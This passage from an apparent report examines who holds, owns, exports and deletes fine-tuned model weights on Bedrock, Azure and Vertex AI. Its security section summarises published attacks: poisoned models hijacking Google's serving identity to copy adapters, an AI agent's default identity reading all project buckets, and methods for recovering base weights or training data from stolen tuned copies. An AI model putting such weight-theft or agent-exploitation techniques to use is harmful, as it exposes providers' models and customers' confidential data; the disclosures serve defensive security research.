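When the base model is open, none of these precautions is needed, and the same companies treat the tuned weights quite differently. *From research to production*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes tuning an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Vertex AI to solve school mathematics problems. The tuning service ran full fine-tuning for three epochs and wrote the model to a storage bucket in the customer's project. One command copied the files to another machine, where the tuned model solved about 68.8% of a standard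 set of test problems. If the insurer had tuned Llama this way, it could move the model to Amazon, run it on its own servers or keep it after Google stopped supporting it.

Amazon's practice outside Nova is similar. A team that trains an open model on SageMaker typically has the weights in a bucket in its own account, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, a repost of an AWS article. If the team wants Bedrock to run the model, it imports the files. The article explains how a research team can safely let another team's account read those files. Nova customers don't have this problem because they don't hold the files.

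A customer who tunes an open model may still not receive the tuned version. Microsoft offers tuning of four open models in the same Foundry service as OpenAI's closed models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. Its ban on downloading models tuned through the catalogue doesn't appear to exempt open ones, so tuned versions of these four probably stay in Microsoft's storage too. A Llama model tuned inside Bedrock also seems to go to a bucket that AWS owns.

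A customer gets the weights only if the maker lets the base model leave the platform and the provider's tuning service hands over the files. If the base model is open but the service withholds the files, the customer can tune the model elsewhere and keep the result. For Gemini, GPT-4.1 or Nova, no other platform would provide the files.

### Who owns the tuned model

AWS's service terms give customers "exclusive use" of models they customise in Bedrock. Outside model makers can't access these models. AWS promises not to access or use them either, except as needed to maintain or provide Bedrock or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

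The clause does not call the model the customer's property, whereas AWS classes the text a model generates as "Your Content". The insurer's claim codes are therefore its own content, but it has only an exclusive right to use the model that produces them. The distinction is probably deliberate, since Amazon could hardly give a customer ownership of a full-rank Nova model that is mostly Amazon's work, or of a tuned Claude model that contains Anthropic's work.

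The clause is also in the Bedrock part of the terms, so it is unclear whether it covers Nova weights that a customer has trained in SageMaker but not yet imported. Those weights are in an escrow bucket. According to AWS's documentation, only the customer's account can access them, but AWS can change its documentation more easily than its contract.

For Claude, the insurer also had a contract with Anthropic. Under the August 2025 version, the customer keeps its rights in what it sends and owns the answers it gets back, and neither side gains any other rights in the other's intellectual property unless the terms expressly grant them. The insurer sent the training examples, but the tuned weights are neither something it sent nor an answer it got back, so the safest reading is that it could use its tuned Claude but owned none of it.

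A customer with exclusive use of a tuned model is still responsible for what the model does. AWS promises to defend customers against third-party claims that Nova's output infringes copyright or other rights, but not against claims that arise only because of the customer's tuning. If the insurer had included a publisher's legal handbook in its tuning examples and the tuned model reproduced passages from it, the insurer would have to defend itself. Anthropic's terms similarly exclude claims that arise from a customer's modifications.

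Microsoft's promise of exclusive use and Google's classification of adapter weights as customer data don't come from contracts, and the terms a customer signs may commit the provider to more or less. Google's classification is the most favourable to customers, and it is relevant to a question European customers can now raise.

### Whether EU law gives a right to the weights

Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch provider and take their data with them. The main right, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, is to leave at any time on at most two months' notice. The rules cover most off-the-shelf cloud services, according to Mondaq's *The EU Data Act*, and apply to providers outside the EU that serve customers inside it. A narrow exemption covers services built for one customer and not sold widely. A tuned model is made for one customer,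 but the tuning service is sold to everyone, so the exemption is unlikely to help the three providers.

The German insurer leaving Azure could certainly ask for its emails, its prompts and the model's answers. Whether it could ask for the tuned weights depends on how the Act defines exportable data. The definition covers input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates directly or indirectly, or helps to generate. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, calls the definition broad, but it excludes trade secrets and anything protected by the intellectual property rights of the provider or a third party.

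The insurer's argument is strongest for an adapter. The numbers in $A$ and $B$ exist only because the insurer used the service, and training computed them from the insurer's own examples, so they are at least "indirectly generated" by its use. An adapter doesn't contain the base model, so exporting it wouldn't reveal OpenAI's main secret. A Google customer could add that Google itself has called such weights customer data. The law is also meant to stop customers being trapped by the cost of starting again, and a company that has tuned a model it cannot move is in that position.

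The providers can argue that tuned weights are part of the machinery that turns input into output, rather than input or output themselves, and the contracts on Bedrock treat them separately from output. Even an adapter can reveal secrets, because the dimensions of its matrices $A$ and $B$ give those of the matrices they modify, which Google, for one, has not published for Gemini. The exclusion for third parties' rights lets Microsoft rely on OpenAI's secrets as well as its own.

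The Act also has a category called digital assets, which includes applications but covers only things the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider it is leaving. The insurer's right to use a tuned GPT-4.1 comes from that contract, so the model doesn't seem to qualify. A tuned Llama could qualify, because Meta's licence gives the insurer a separate right to use it.

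Providers have a very strong case for withholding a complete set of weights. A full-rank or merged Nova model is Amazon's model with the customer's changes mixed in, so handing it over would also give away Nova. The case is weaker for an adapter. Customers can argue that the trade-secret exception lets a provider withhold data about the internal workings of its service only if doing so doesn't impede or delay the switch. Still, a court would probably be reluctant to treat learned weights as ordinary customer data unless the law were clearer, and there doesn't seem to be a ruling yet.

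A right to export the adapter might also achieve little. An adapter for Gemini works only with Gemini, so a customer that left Google for Amazon could not use it. The right would be valuable mainly where two providers host the same base model. For example, a company with a tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's own service will lose it months before Azure plans to stop running tuned versions. OpenAI could send the adapter directly to Microsoft, which already has the base model. The customer would never see the file, and OpenAI's secrets would be no more exposed than they are now. Neither company appears to offer such a transfer.

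The Data Act requires a provider's contract to list all the categories of data and digital assets that the customer can take away, as Taylor Wessing explains. AWS incorporates a Data Act addendum into its service terms for customers the law covers. Customers can check whether the list includes tuned models before they tune anything. If it doesn't, they can decide whether to choose a model they could take with them.

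## Deletion, expiry and retirement

A customer that leaves a platform can't take its tuned weights, but it can ask the provider to delete them. An insurer whose model repeats claimants' diagnoses would want the weights deleted even if it stayed on the platform. One deletion rarely removes everything, because the provider keeps the deployment, the stored model, its checkpoints and any copies in other regions as separate items.

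### Deployments and stored models

Deleting a deployment takes the model out of service but leaves the stored weights in place on all three platforms. AWS's *Deploy a custom model for on-demand inference* warns that deleting a deployment is irreversible, which Bedrock customers could easily misread as applying to the model too. The custom model stays in Amazon's storage, and the customer can create a new deployment from it. Removing the model takes a separate command, DeleteCustomModel, which AWS (2023) lists in its definition of the Bedrock API.

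On Azure, a customer can delete a deployment through the Foundry portal, the command line or the API. This ends the hourly hosting fee, but Microsoft keeps storing the fine-tuned model for free until the customer deletes it too.

According to Google Cloud's *Delete a model from Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry*, a customer must undeploy a model, meaning detach it from its endpoint, before deleting it. Deleting the model also removes all its versions and evaluations. Google Cloud's *Undeploy a model and delete the endpoint* describes deleting the endpoint as optional.

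| Action | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: delete a deployment | The deployment | The custom model and all copies |
| Bedrock: delete the custom model | The model in that region | Copies in other regions and, for an imported Nova model, probably the escrow files |
| Azure: delete a deployment | The deployment | The tuned model and its checkpoints |
| Azure: delete the tuned model | The model in that resource | Checkpoints copied elsewhere, and possibly the original checkpoints |
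| Google: undeploy the model | The link between model and endpoint | The endpoint and the registry model |
| Google: delete the registry model | The model, its versions and evaluations | Empty endpoints, copies in other registries and possibly tuning checkpoints |

Deletion is least certain for checkpoints, because Google doesn't say whether deleting a tuned Gemini model removes them. It presents them as parts of one tuned model, so deleting the model probably deletes them too. Customers can't easily check, because requests to a checkpoint's endpoint fail once the checkpoint is undeployed, whether or not Google still has the file. According to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*, a job of fewer than ten epochs saves about one checkpoint per epoch, and a longer job saves about ten in total. Customers who don't need the intermediate checkpoints can avoid uncertainty about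 their deletion by saving only the last one.

On Azure, each checkpoint has its own identifier, which a customer can use to deploy it without the final model. Customers should therefore assume that they need to delete each one separately until they have seen it disappear from the list.

### When Google did not allow deletion

For a while, some customers couldn't delete tuned Google models. In *Document AI processor cannot be removed* (2024), a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, a customer reported being unable to delete a model behind a document-reading tool. According to the error message, the model had to be deleted from the "tuning side", which the customer couldn't find. Others got the same error with models they had tuned in Vertex AI. One of them found the tuning page, but it had no delete option.

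Google later listed the problem as a known issue. *About supervised fine-tuning for Gemini models*, a third-party copy of Google's guide from when only the Gemini 2.0 Flash models could be tuned, states that customers can't delete a tuned Gemini model from the registry. It adds that an idle model incurs no inference costs, but this doesn't help a customer worried about the data.

By December 2025 Google Cloud had dropped the issue from its own version of the guide. Its documentation now has a section on deleting tuned Gemini models, which customers can do by sending a request that names the project, region and model, or with a few lines of Python. An administrator who gave up on deleting a tuned model in 2024 may want to check the registry again, since Google may still be storing it.

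### Files in Nova's escrow buckets

AWS has given customers two different answers about cleaning up Nova weights. The *Amazon Nova customization FAQs* only tell customers to contact AWS support. In its guide to iterative training, AWS says it keeps checkpoints indefinitely "unless explicitly deleted" and suggests using lifecycle policies, which are storage rules that delete or archive files after a set time.

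The FAQ is probably older than the guide. It has no date, but it refers to a "service-managed" bucket, as AWS did in 2025, when customers couldn't open these buckets and would have had to ask support to delete the files. The guide covers the newer Nova 2 Lite and describes access through permissions in the customer's own account, so customers can probably delete the files directly now.

Some doubt remains about whether customers can delete the weights themselves, because AWS's guide doesn't include a delete command or name the permission needed. It is even less certain that they can set lifecycle policies, since a bucket's owner normally does that and Amazon owns these buckets. A customer could test deletion by running a small training job, trying to delete the result, and checking whether its address still works. If the deletion fails, the customer can still ask AWS support.

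AWS also suggests moving old checkpoints to S3 Glacier, its cheaper archive storage, but Amazon still holds the weights in an archived checkpoint. Customers have good reason to keep at least one checkpoint, because AWS advises going back to the previous one if a new round of training makes the model worse.

### Automatic expiry

On Azure, Microsoft automatically deletes a tuned model's deployment if no one has requested an answer from it for more than 15 days. The stored model is unaffected, and the customer can deploy it again at any time. The rule mostly saves customers money, because the hosting fee runs whether or not anyone uses the model. At Microsoft's 2024 price of $1.70 an hour, an idle deployment would cost $612 in 15 days. But a customer that uses a model only occasionally, such as an insurer handling storm claims, could find it offline when it is needed.

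Deployments on the Developer tier, Azure's cheap option for testing, last for much less time. When Microsoft launched the tier, davevoutila (2025) wrote in *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* that these deployments are deleted automatically after 24 hours to keep capacity free for other customers. Customers can redeploy to continue testing. Microsoft's newer deployment guide doesn't mention the 24-hour limit, so it may have changed since the preview.

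Bedrock also has a 15-day rule, with a harsher effect. AWS warns that existing customers may lose access to a Legacy base model after 15 days of inactivity, and it doesn't promise to restore that access. A customer with a tuned version of a Legacy model should therefore send it occasional requests during quiet periods.

None of these rules deletes stored weights. A storage charge on their bill reminds Nova customers that they have a stored model, but Azure customers get no such reminder.

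### Deleting every copy

Suppose the insurer tuned GPT-4.1 mini for three epochs in Azure's Sweden Central region, which left three checkpoints. It copied the last checkpoint to a resource in North Central US and set up a Standard deployment in each region. To remove everything, it would have to:

1. delete the deployment in Sweden Central
2. delete the deployment in North Central US
3. delete the copied checkpoint in North Central US, which would survive deletion of the original
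4. delete the tuned model in Sweden Central
5. delete each of the three original checkpoints that Azure still lists after step 4
6. delete the uploaded training and validation files, which contain the claims emails themselves.

That makes four deletions for the deployments and models, and up to three more for the checkpoints. If a consultancy had tuned the model in its own tenant, the insurer could delete only what was in the insurer's own tenant and would have to ask the consultancy to delete the rest.

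The insurer can't delete the temporary copies that Azure makes for Global Standard deployments and Global training, so it has to rely on Microsoft to clear them.

The list would be longer on Amazon. Suppose the insurer tuned Nova Lite through SageMaker in three rounds, imported the result into Bedrock in Northern Virginia and copied it to Oregon. AWS offers on-demand deployment of tuned Nova models only in Northern Virginia, so the Oregon copy would need reserved capacity, if Amazon sells it there for this model. The insurer would have to delete the on-demand deployment, give up the reserved capacity, delete both custom models in Bedrock and remove the files of all three training rounds from the escrow bucket. If the insurer used LoRA, each round may have left both an adapter and a complete merged model to remove.

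On Google Cloud, a three-epoch Gemini tuning job would leave three endpoints. The insurer would presumably have to undeploy the model from all three before deleting it, then do the same for a copy in a second region, if Google allows one.

A second copy may not be necessary for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google Cloud tunes that model in the broad "us" and "eu" locations and can serve the tuned model through a global endpoint. The insurer would then have one registry entry to delete, but machines on several continents might have loaded the adapter. The serving system in Google's 2023 design cached adapters, and a customer presumably cannot clear those caches.

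### What deletion proves

Customers get little proof that the provider has erased their weights. On Google Cloud, a successful request to delete a tuned model returns a status code and an empty message. This confirms that Google accepted the request, but not that it erased every copy.

Large storage systems commonly keep deleted data for a while, either in backups or in a "soft-deleted" state that lets an administrator undo a mistake. The deletion instructions described above don't say how long. Any limit would come from the provider's general data-processing terms, and would apply only if those terms cover tuned weights. Google's customers have the best argument that they do, because Google has classified adapter weights as customer data. Bedrock's terms don't call a tuned model the customer's content, so a promise to delete content might not include it. Before tuning a model, a customer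 with strict deletion duties should ask how long backups last and whether the provider will confirm the deletion in writing.

Customers can get some indirect evidence of deletion. On Bedrock, a customer that used its own key should see in its activity log that the grant for that key has retired. For Nova's escrow files, the storage charge should stop. A backup could still exist in either case. Permanently destroying the key would make any remaining encrypted copy unreadable, including backups, along with everything else encrypted with the same key.

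### When the base model retires

A tuned model also stops working when the provider retires its base model, even if the customer hasn't deleted it. A tuned model that is a complete set of weights could run without the base model, but the customer can use it only while the provider keeps serving it.

On Bedrock, customers can lose the use of a tuned model well before the base model's official end-of-life date. Once a base model enters Legacy status, customers can keep their existing deployments and create new on-demand ones, but AWS doesn't sell them new reserved capacity. AWS doesn't list tuned versions of Claude 3 Haiku for on-demand deployment, so they need reserved capacity. A customer in Oregon who had none when the base model became Legacy in March 2026 effectively couldn't use its tuned model for the six months before the base model's end of life, although Amazon presumably still had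 the weights.

Customers who tuned Llama 3.3 70B are better off, because AWS offers on-demand deployment for their models. The base model entered Legacy status on 30 September 2026, and customers can keep deploying their versions until 30 March 2027. Full-rank Nova models need reserved capacity on Bedrock, so they would be in the same position as tuned Claude models once Amazon retires their base. It isn't clear whether Bedrock's schedule also applies to Nova models running on SageMaker.

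Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched on or after 7 September 2026 will have a Legacy period of six months, but some will have only 45 days. Each model's information card states which applies. Customers should check the card before paying for tuning, because they would have to tune and test a replacement on another model within that period.

Microsoft sets separate dates for the end of training and the end of use. If training on GPT-4.1 ends in April 2027, the earliest date on Microsoft's schedule, the insurer could run its tuned version for another six months but couldn't recreate it. An accidental deletion in May 2027 would be permanent unless the insurer had copied a checkpoint to another resource.

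Google has repeatedly changed its retirement dates. In *Vertex*, a post on Google Cloud's community forum, a customer quoted an email from Google saying that Gemini 1.0 Pro would end on 9 April 2025, "including all fine-tuned versions". Google Cloud later gave 21 April as the retirement date for Gemini 1.0. The email also said that tuned models based on the second release of Gemini 1.5 would end on 24 September 2025, but it didn't mention those based on the first release. When the customer asked about them, the reply was to watch the release notes.

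Later tuned models also had expiry dates tied to their base models. Cristobal reported in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model* that Vertex AI showed a tuned model expiring on 5 February 2026, the retirement date then set for its base model. By March, Google had moved the base model's retirement to 1 June.

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* announced in April 2026 that the retirement of Gemini 2.5 would move to 16 October. That gave the customer running a production service on tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro four months beyond the June deadline. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another customer with a tuned model cited 20 October and asked whether the model would stop working then. A third, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, described a notice from Google that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended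 Lifecycle Access" in October. It is unclear from either post whether the extension covers tuned versions, so some may still be running.

### Whether retirement erases the weights

Retirement seems to stop customers from using their tuned weights, but it may not erase them. Google defines a retired model as "permanently deactivated" and says that requests to it typically return a "not found" error. AWS says only that requests fail, and neither company mentions deleting customers' tuned weights. Microsoft's published dates cover only training and use.

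In *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, which concerns Google's separate API for developers, a developer could still see a tuned model in the list of tuned models, although code that had worked the day before now failed. This is some evidence that Google can switch off a tuned model without removing its record. The list entry doesn't prove that the model's file is still stored, and Vertex AI may behave differently.

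AWS's rule on Nova checkpoints suggests that the files remain after Amazon retires the base model. If Amazon retired Nova Lite and the insurer did nothing, the escrow bucket would presumably still hold the weights, and the insurer would keep paying to store a model it couldn't run.

The base model may also outlast its retirement, because AWS allows private arrangements for continued access, which would be impossible if Amazon had erased every copy. An adapter left in storage could then still work for anyone who had both it and the base model. Retirement therefore doesn't remove the claims data that a tuned model may have memorised. The insurer should delete its tuned model, preferably before the retirement date, because the deletion commands may not work on it afterwards.

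Moving to a newer base model means training again. An adapter's matrices fit the model they were trained with, and a newer model would have different weights even if its matrices were the same size. Google has offered a shortcut called "rebasing", described in Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its tuning service. The customer names the old tuned model and can change the training settings, which suggests that Google runs the tuning job again on the newer model. The September 2025 version of the page covers moves from Google's older Bison models to Gemini and from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5. In the second case, Google by default puts the new model at the old endpoint, so the customer's software can keep using the same address. Google doesn't say there whether it deletes the old weights, so a customer that rebases should check the registry for the earlier model.

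## Leaks, attacks and what a thief would get

Someone could steal any weights that a provider hasn't erased. Most of what the three companies publish about storage describes how it should work. Security researchers have checked parts of it by attacking their own test projects, mostly on Google's platform, and at least twice reached model files that the platform should have kept from them.

### ModeLeak

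*ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in Vertex AI. The Hacker News (2024) reported them that November. The first was that Google ran training jobs with a customer's own code under an identity that could read every storage bucket and database table in the customer's project. An employee who could start such a job could therefore read files that nobody had meant to share with them. At the insurer, those would include the claims emails in the training set.

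The second flaw exposed tuned weights. Customers can deploy models from elsewhere, such as a public library, and these models can contain a hidden program. Unit 42 built such a model and deployed it in its test project. The program ran in the Google-run tenant project and took on the identity of Google's prediction service, which gave it access to the files of every model deployed from the same customer project, including those deployed by other teams.

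The researchers copied ordinary machine-learning models in full. Google had greyed out the export button for tuned language models, but the researchers also copied those models' adapter files from the tenant project's storage. They don't report reaching the weights of any base language model, and they don't name the one they had tuned. Their screenshots and file names date from late 2023 and export was switched off, so it was probably one of Google's closed Bison models, the predecessors of Gemini.

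Unit 42 found an adapter in a bucket that belonged to the prediction service's tenant project, as Google's 2023 paper had described. This is a rare outside check on a provider's own account of its storage.

Unit 42 says Google has fixed both flaws but doesn't say how. Unit 42 advises customers to let very few people deploy models and to keep test projects separate from production. A data scientist at the insurer who wants to try a free model from the internet should do it in a project that doesn't contain the claims model.

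### Later flaws on Google's platform

In ModeLeak, the attacker had to get a poisoned model into the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a way to do this with only the victim's project ID, which is often public. Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI put uploaded models in a temporary bucket with a predictable name. An outsider could create a bucket with that name first, receive the victim's upload and swap in a poisoned model before Google's service read it. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran inside Google's serving system.

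Hadad, who also works for Unit 42, found that the stolen identity could read the storage of other deployments in the same tenant project. In the test project, Hadad used it to open a complete model built with Google's TensorFlow, including the trained weights. That was a customer-built model rather than a tuned Gemini, and Hadad doesn't mention adapters. But the identity has the same name as the one in ModeLeak. Google's earlier fix either left this access in place or blocked it only temporarily.

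On 31 March 2026, Google changed the upload code to add a random ending to bucket names, and on 15 April it added a check that the bucket belongs to the customer's own project. Both fixes protect the upload, but Hadad describes no change to what the serving identity may read, so another flaw that let an outsider run code under that identity might expose the same files. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw.

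Google had made the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the toolkit. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. It lists "model theft" as one possible result but doesn't specify which models. GCVE (2026), another catalogue, published the flaw on 20 February and records no exploitation. Google fixed this flaw in version 1.133.0, but Hadad found the upload flaw in 1.139.0, which suggests that Google fixed one instance without finding the other.

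A thief who wants a customer's data may not need the model. In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers deployed an AI agent on Vertex AI and used it to obtain the identity that Google assigns to such agents by default. That identity could read all the storage buckets in the customer's project. The researchers don't mention tuned models, but a customer's training examples are in its own buckets, where they are far easier to read than anything a model has learned from them. Google responded by revising its documentation and recommending that customers run agents under an account with narrower permissions.

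### Azure and Bedrock

The published flaws on the other two platforms are either too vague to connect to tuned weights or concern something else.

Microsoft fixed a flaw in Azure OpenAI in August 2025 that scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53767* (2025), an attacker could exploit it over the network without logging in and gain extra privileges. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* covers a later flaw of the same type, which required a basic account and which Microsoft lists as fixed and not exploited. CVELogic's *microsoft azure_ai_foundry CVE Vulnerabilities (2)* adds two 2026 flaws in Foundry, one of them also rated 10. An attacker could do serious damage with a flaw rated 10, possibly to tuned models, but the descriptions don't cover that.

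Unit 42's *Lost in Resolution* describes a flaw, found in late 2024, in which Azure could assign one web address to several customers' OpenAI resources. Requests could then go to the wrong server, which put prompts and answers at risk, but not weights.

OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) collects reports about a tool that runs code for AI agents. Amazon had promised that the tool's sandbox was cut off from the network, but data could still leave it. VPN Central's *Researchers outline eight AWS Bedrock attack paths that could expose enterprise data* summarises research on loose permissions around Bedrock, such as those for logs and connected services. Neither source concerns the place where Bedrock stores custom models.

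Unit 42 has examined Vertex AI repeatedly and explains what it did at length, whereas Microsoft's advisories are only a few lines long. The greater detail published about Vertex AI doesn't show that Google guards tuned weights worse than the others do.

None of these disclosures describes an actual theft of a tuned closed model from any of the three platforms. In the cases that bear directly on model files, the researchers took only their own files. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief using Google's serving identity would have looked like Google's own software, whose routine reads don't appear in the customer's access logs.

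### What each stolen file is worth

What a thief could do with the insurer's tuned weights would depend on the form in which the provider stored them.

An adapter for a closed model doesn't run without its base model, and collecting a thousand adapters for the same model wouldn't help, because none of them contains the base. A competitor might still be interested in an adapter's rank and matrix dimensions. Unit 42 warned that stolen adapters would let attackers "replicate your custom tuning". That is right for an open base model, which anyone can download, but someone who stole a Gemini adapter would also need the Gemini base model.

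A stolen adapter can become more valuable later. If the base model leaked two years after the theft, the thief could use the adapter with it immediately, even if the provider's copy had since been deleted.

A thief with a complete copy needs only suitable hardware and software to run it. The 20-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes 40 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single high-end AI chip. The files may not include the program that connects the matrices in the right order, so the thief of a Nova model might have to work out its design or steal Amazon's serving software too. The thief could then run Amazon's model with the insurer's small changes. If the tuning made it worse at general tasks, further training could repair some of that.

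Stealing both forms from the same job is worse for the maker. A LoRA job for Nova on SageMaker leaves an adapter and a merged model, and the thief can subtract one from the other:

$$W_{\text{base}} = W_{\text{merged}} - \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If the customer used Amazon's blending setting, the factor $\lambda$ also multiplies the last term. The result is Amazon's original Nova, exact except for rounding, and getting it takes only one customer's output.

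| What the thief takes | Does it run? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a closed model | No | Matrix dimensions, rank and possibly traces of the examples |
| Adapter for an open model | Yes, with the public base model | The customer's tuned model |
| Full-rank tuned model | Yes | The maker's model with the customer's changes |
| Adapter and merged model from one job | Yes | The customer's tuned model and the maker's original |
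| Several merged models without their adapters | Yes | The tuned models and, with some computation, the maker's original |

### Recovering the original from several tuned versions

The last row rests on Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. Their attacker has several merged models that started from the same base, but neither the base nor the adapters. For one matrix, version $i$ is

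$$W'_i = W + M_i$$

where $M_i$ is the low-rank change that version's training made. Subtracting one version from another removes $W$ and leaves $M_1 - M_2$. If both adapters had rank 16, the difference has rank 32 at most, although an ordinary matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 would have rank 4,096. Two files with such a simple difference must share a base. Horwitz and colleagues used this to estimate the ranks of unknown adapters, correctly in all of several hundred combinations, and to detect a model with a different base that they had slipped into a set.

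Two versions still don't determine $W$, because a rank-32 difference can be split into two rank-16 parts in infinitely many ways, each giving a different candidate for the base. A third version rules out most or all of these candidates, because subtracting the right $W$ from any version must leave a low-rank matrix. Three versions would be enough in principle if the numbers were exact and the adapters unrelated.

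In practice Horwitz and colleagues search for the $W$ and the changes $M_i$ that fit all the versions best:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W'_i - (W + M_i)\rVert^2 \quad \text{with each } M_i \text{ of rank at most } r$$

The software first guesses that $W$ is the average of all the versions. It subtracts this guess from each version and keeps only the $r$ strongest components of each difference as an estimate of $M_i$. Then it subtracts those estimates from the versions, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. Starting with a low rank $r$ and raising it step by step makes the search faster and more accurate. The method doesn't need training data or run the model.

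The researchers tried it on an image classifier (ViT), an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and a language model with 7 billion weights (Mistral-7B), all with public weights so that they could check the answers. The table converts their error measure into a typical error per weight.

| Base model | Tuned versions used | Typical distance of one tuned version from the base | Typical error after recovery |
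|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ranks from 8 to 100 | 6 | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 12 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, after preference tuning | 8 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ |

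The recovered Mistral also gave answers very similar to those of the model before tuning, and the recovered Stable Diffusion produced images nearly identical to the original's. A cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards could run the recovery on Mistral in under five minutes. The fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion came from a public website where hobbyists share them, so the result doesn't depend on adapters made in a laboratory.

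The attack has limited relevance to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It needs the weight files, so a customer who can only send requests cannot use it, however many tuned models they can query. It also needs merged models, and Google and Microsoft probably store adapters. Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tuning unsolved. It is probably the hardest case, since the change to the weights has no low rank to exploit. The largest model they tried was Mistral-7B. Providers may also store weights at two bytes per number, which introduces rounding errors larger than the recovery errors in the table. The thief's version of the base model would then be less exact, though perhaps still good enough to use.

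That leaves Nova's LoRA jobs on SageMaker as the clearest target. Each customer seems to have its own escrow bucket, so a thief would have to break into several or find a customer who had run several separate jobs. Successive rounds of one job would work less well, because every later version contains the first round's changes and the method could leave them in the recovered base. In any case, one bucket would probably hold the adapter next to the merged model, and the thief could subtract the adapter to recover the base.

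Recovering the original weights would gain a thief less here than in the case that worried Horwitz and colleagues, where a maker publishes only a safety-trained model and keeps the earlier version private. The base of a tuned Nova is the Nova that Amazon already sells, which includes safety training. A thief with five merged copies already has five working models. Recovering the original would add a version without the customers' fine-tuning, which could run any other stolen adapters made for it.

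*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still treated this attack as the state of the art and proposed a defence for models on phones. The defence moves the strongest few components of each base matrix into the adapters, part of which stays in secure hardware. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it stopped the attack from recovering the original weights, even with many tuned versions, while two simpler ways of hiding the weights did not. The defence added less than half a percent to the computation.

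The defence is incomplete. The stripped model regained much of its ability after further training on 100,000 examples, which raised its score for matching images to captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. Ahn and colleagues tested their own design and claim practical resistance, not the guarantees of encryption. A cloud provider could more simply store the adapter without a merged copy.

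### What the weights remember of the training data

The insurer has more reason to worry about its claimants' secrets than about Nova's. AWS warns Bedrock customers that a tuned model can reproduce some of its fine-tuning data in its answers. It advises them to filter out confidential material before training or, if they have already trained on it, to delete the model, clean the data and train again. Bedrock doesn't keep the training or validation files after a job, so the tuned weights may be the only trace of the claims emails left in Amazon's custody.

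AWS doesn't say how often tuned models reproduce their training data, and a single rate would mean little because it depends on what the model was trained to produce. The insurer's mail sorter learns to output claim codes and isn't rewarded for reproducing emails. A model tuned to write replies is riskier because the correct answers in its training file contain names and diagnoses. Continued pre-training on company documents is probably the riskiest of the three, since the model is trained to predict the documents themselves. A model is also more likely to memorise an email that appears twenty times in the file or that it trains on for ten epochs.

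Even a small adapter may be large enough to memorise training data. A rank-16 adapter covering 100 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 26 megabytes, while 500 emails of two kilobytes each take one megabyte. The emails would fit, although training is unlikely to use the space efficiently.

The insurer can measure the risk for its own model by adding a few invented claimants with made-up policy numbers to the training file, then trying to get the tuned model to produce them. If the model completes an invented policy number, it has very likely learned some real ones. The test costs little and, unlike a published measurement on another model, covers the exact model, data and settings the insurer uses. Passing doesn't prove the model is safe, because someone else might find better prompts.

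A fine-tuned model can also leak data to people inside the company. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, notes that companies train models on sensitive internal data and then let many users interact with them. The insurer's storage system limits which employees can open a medical file, but a model tuned on those files has no such limits, and everyone who can query it draws on the same weights.

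A thief with a complete copy can look for training data more thoroughly than any user. There are no rate limits, filters or logs. The thief can also compute how probable the model finds any given text $x$ and, with the base model in hand, compare the two:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A high score means that tuning made the text more likely, which suggests that it, or something much like it, was among the examples. The score is only a clue, because tuning on insurance mail makes insurance mail in general more likely. Someone trying to learn whether the insurer had handled a certain person's claim could score sentences containing that person's name, so recovering the base matters to customers as well as to the maker.

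A thief who has only the adapter can't compute $p_{\text{tuned}}$, and reading text directly out of $A$ and $B$ would be much harder. A customer whose provider stores only adapters is therefore better protected against this kind of loss, at least until the base model leaks.

### Whether tuned copies add any risk

A model maker might reasonably dismiss most of this, because the original model is already in the same cloud, and a thief who could break into the provider's systems would target the original rather than the copies. Microsoft, for example, says it hosts its AI platforms entirely on its own servers, so it must hold OpenAI's base models. The customer-tuned models are also mostly small or a generation old.

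The argument seems right for adapters. A thief would have to steal the base model to use an adapter, and a thief who had the base model would gain little from the insurer's claim codes. In ModeLeak, for example, Unit 42 took the adapters but still had no closed language model to run.

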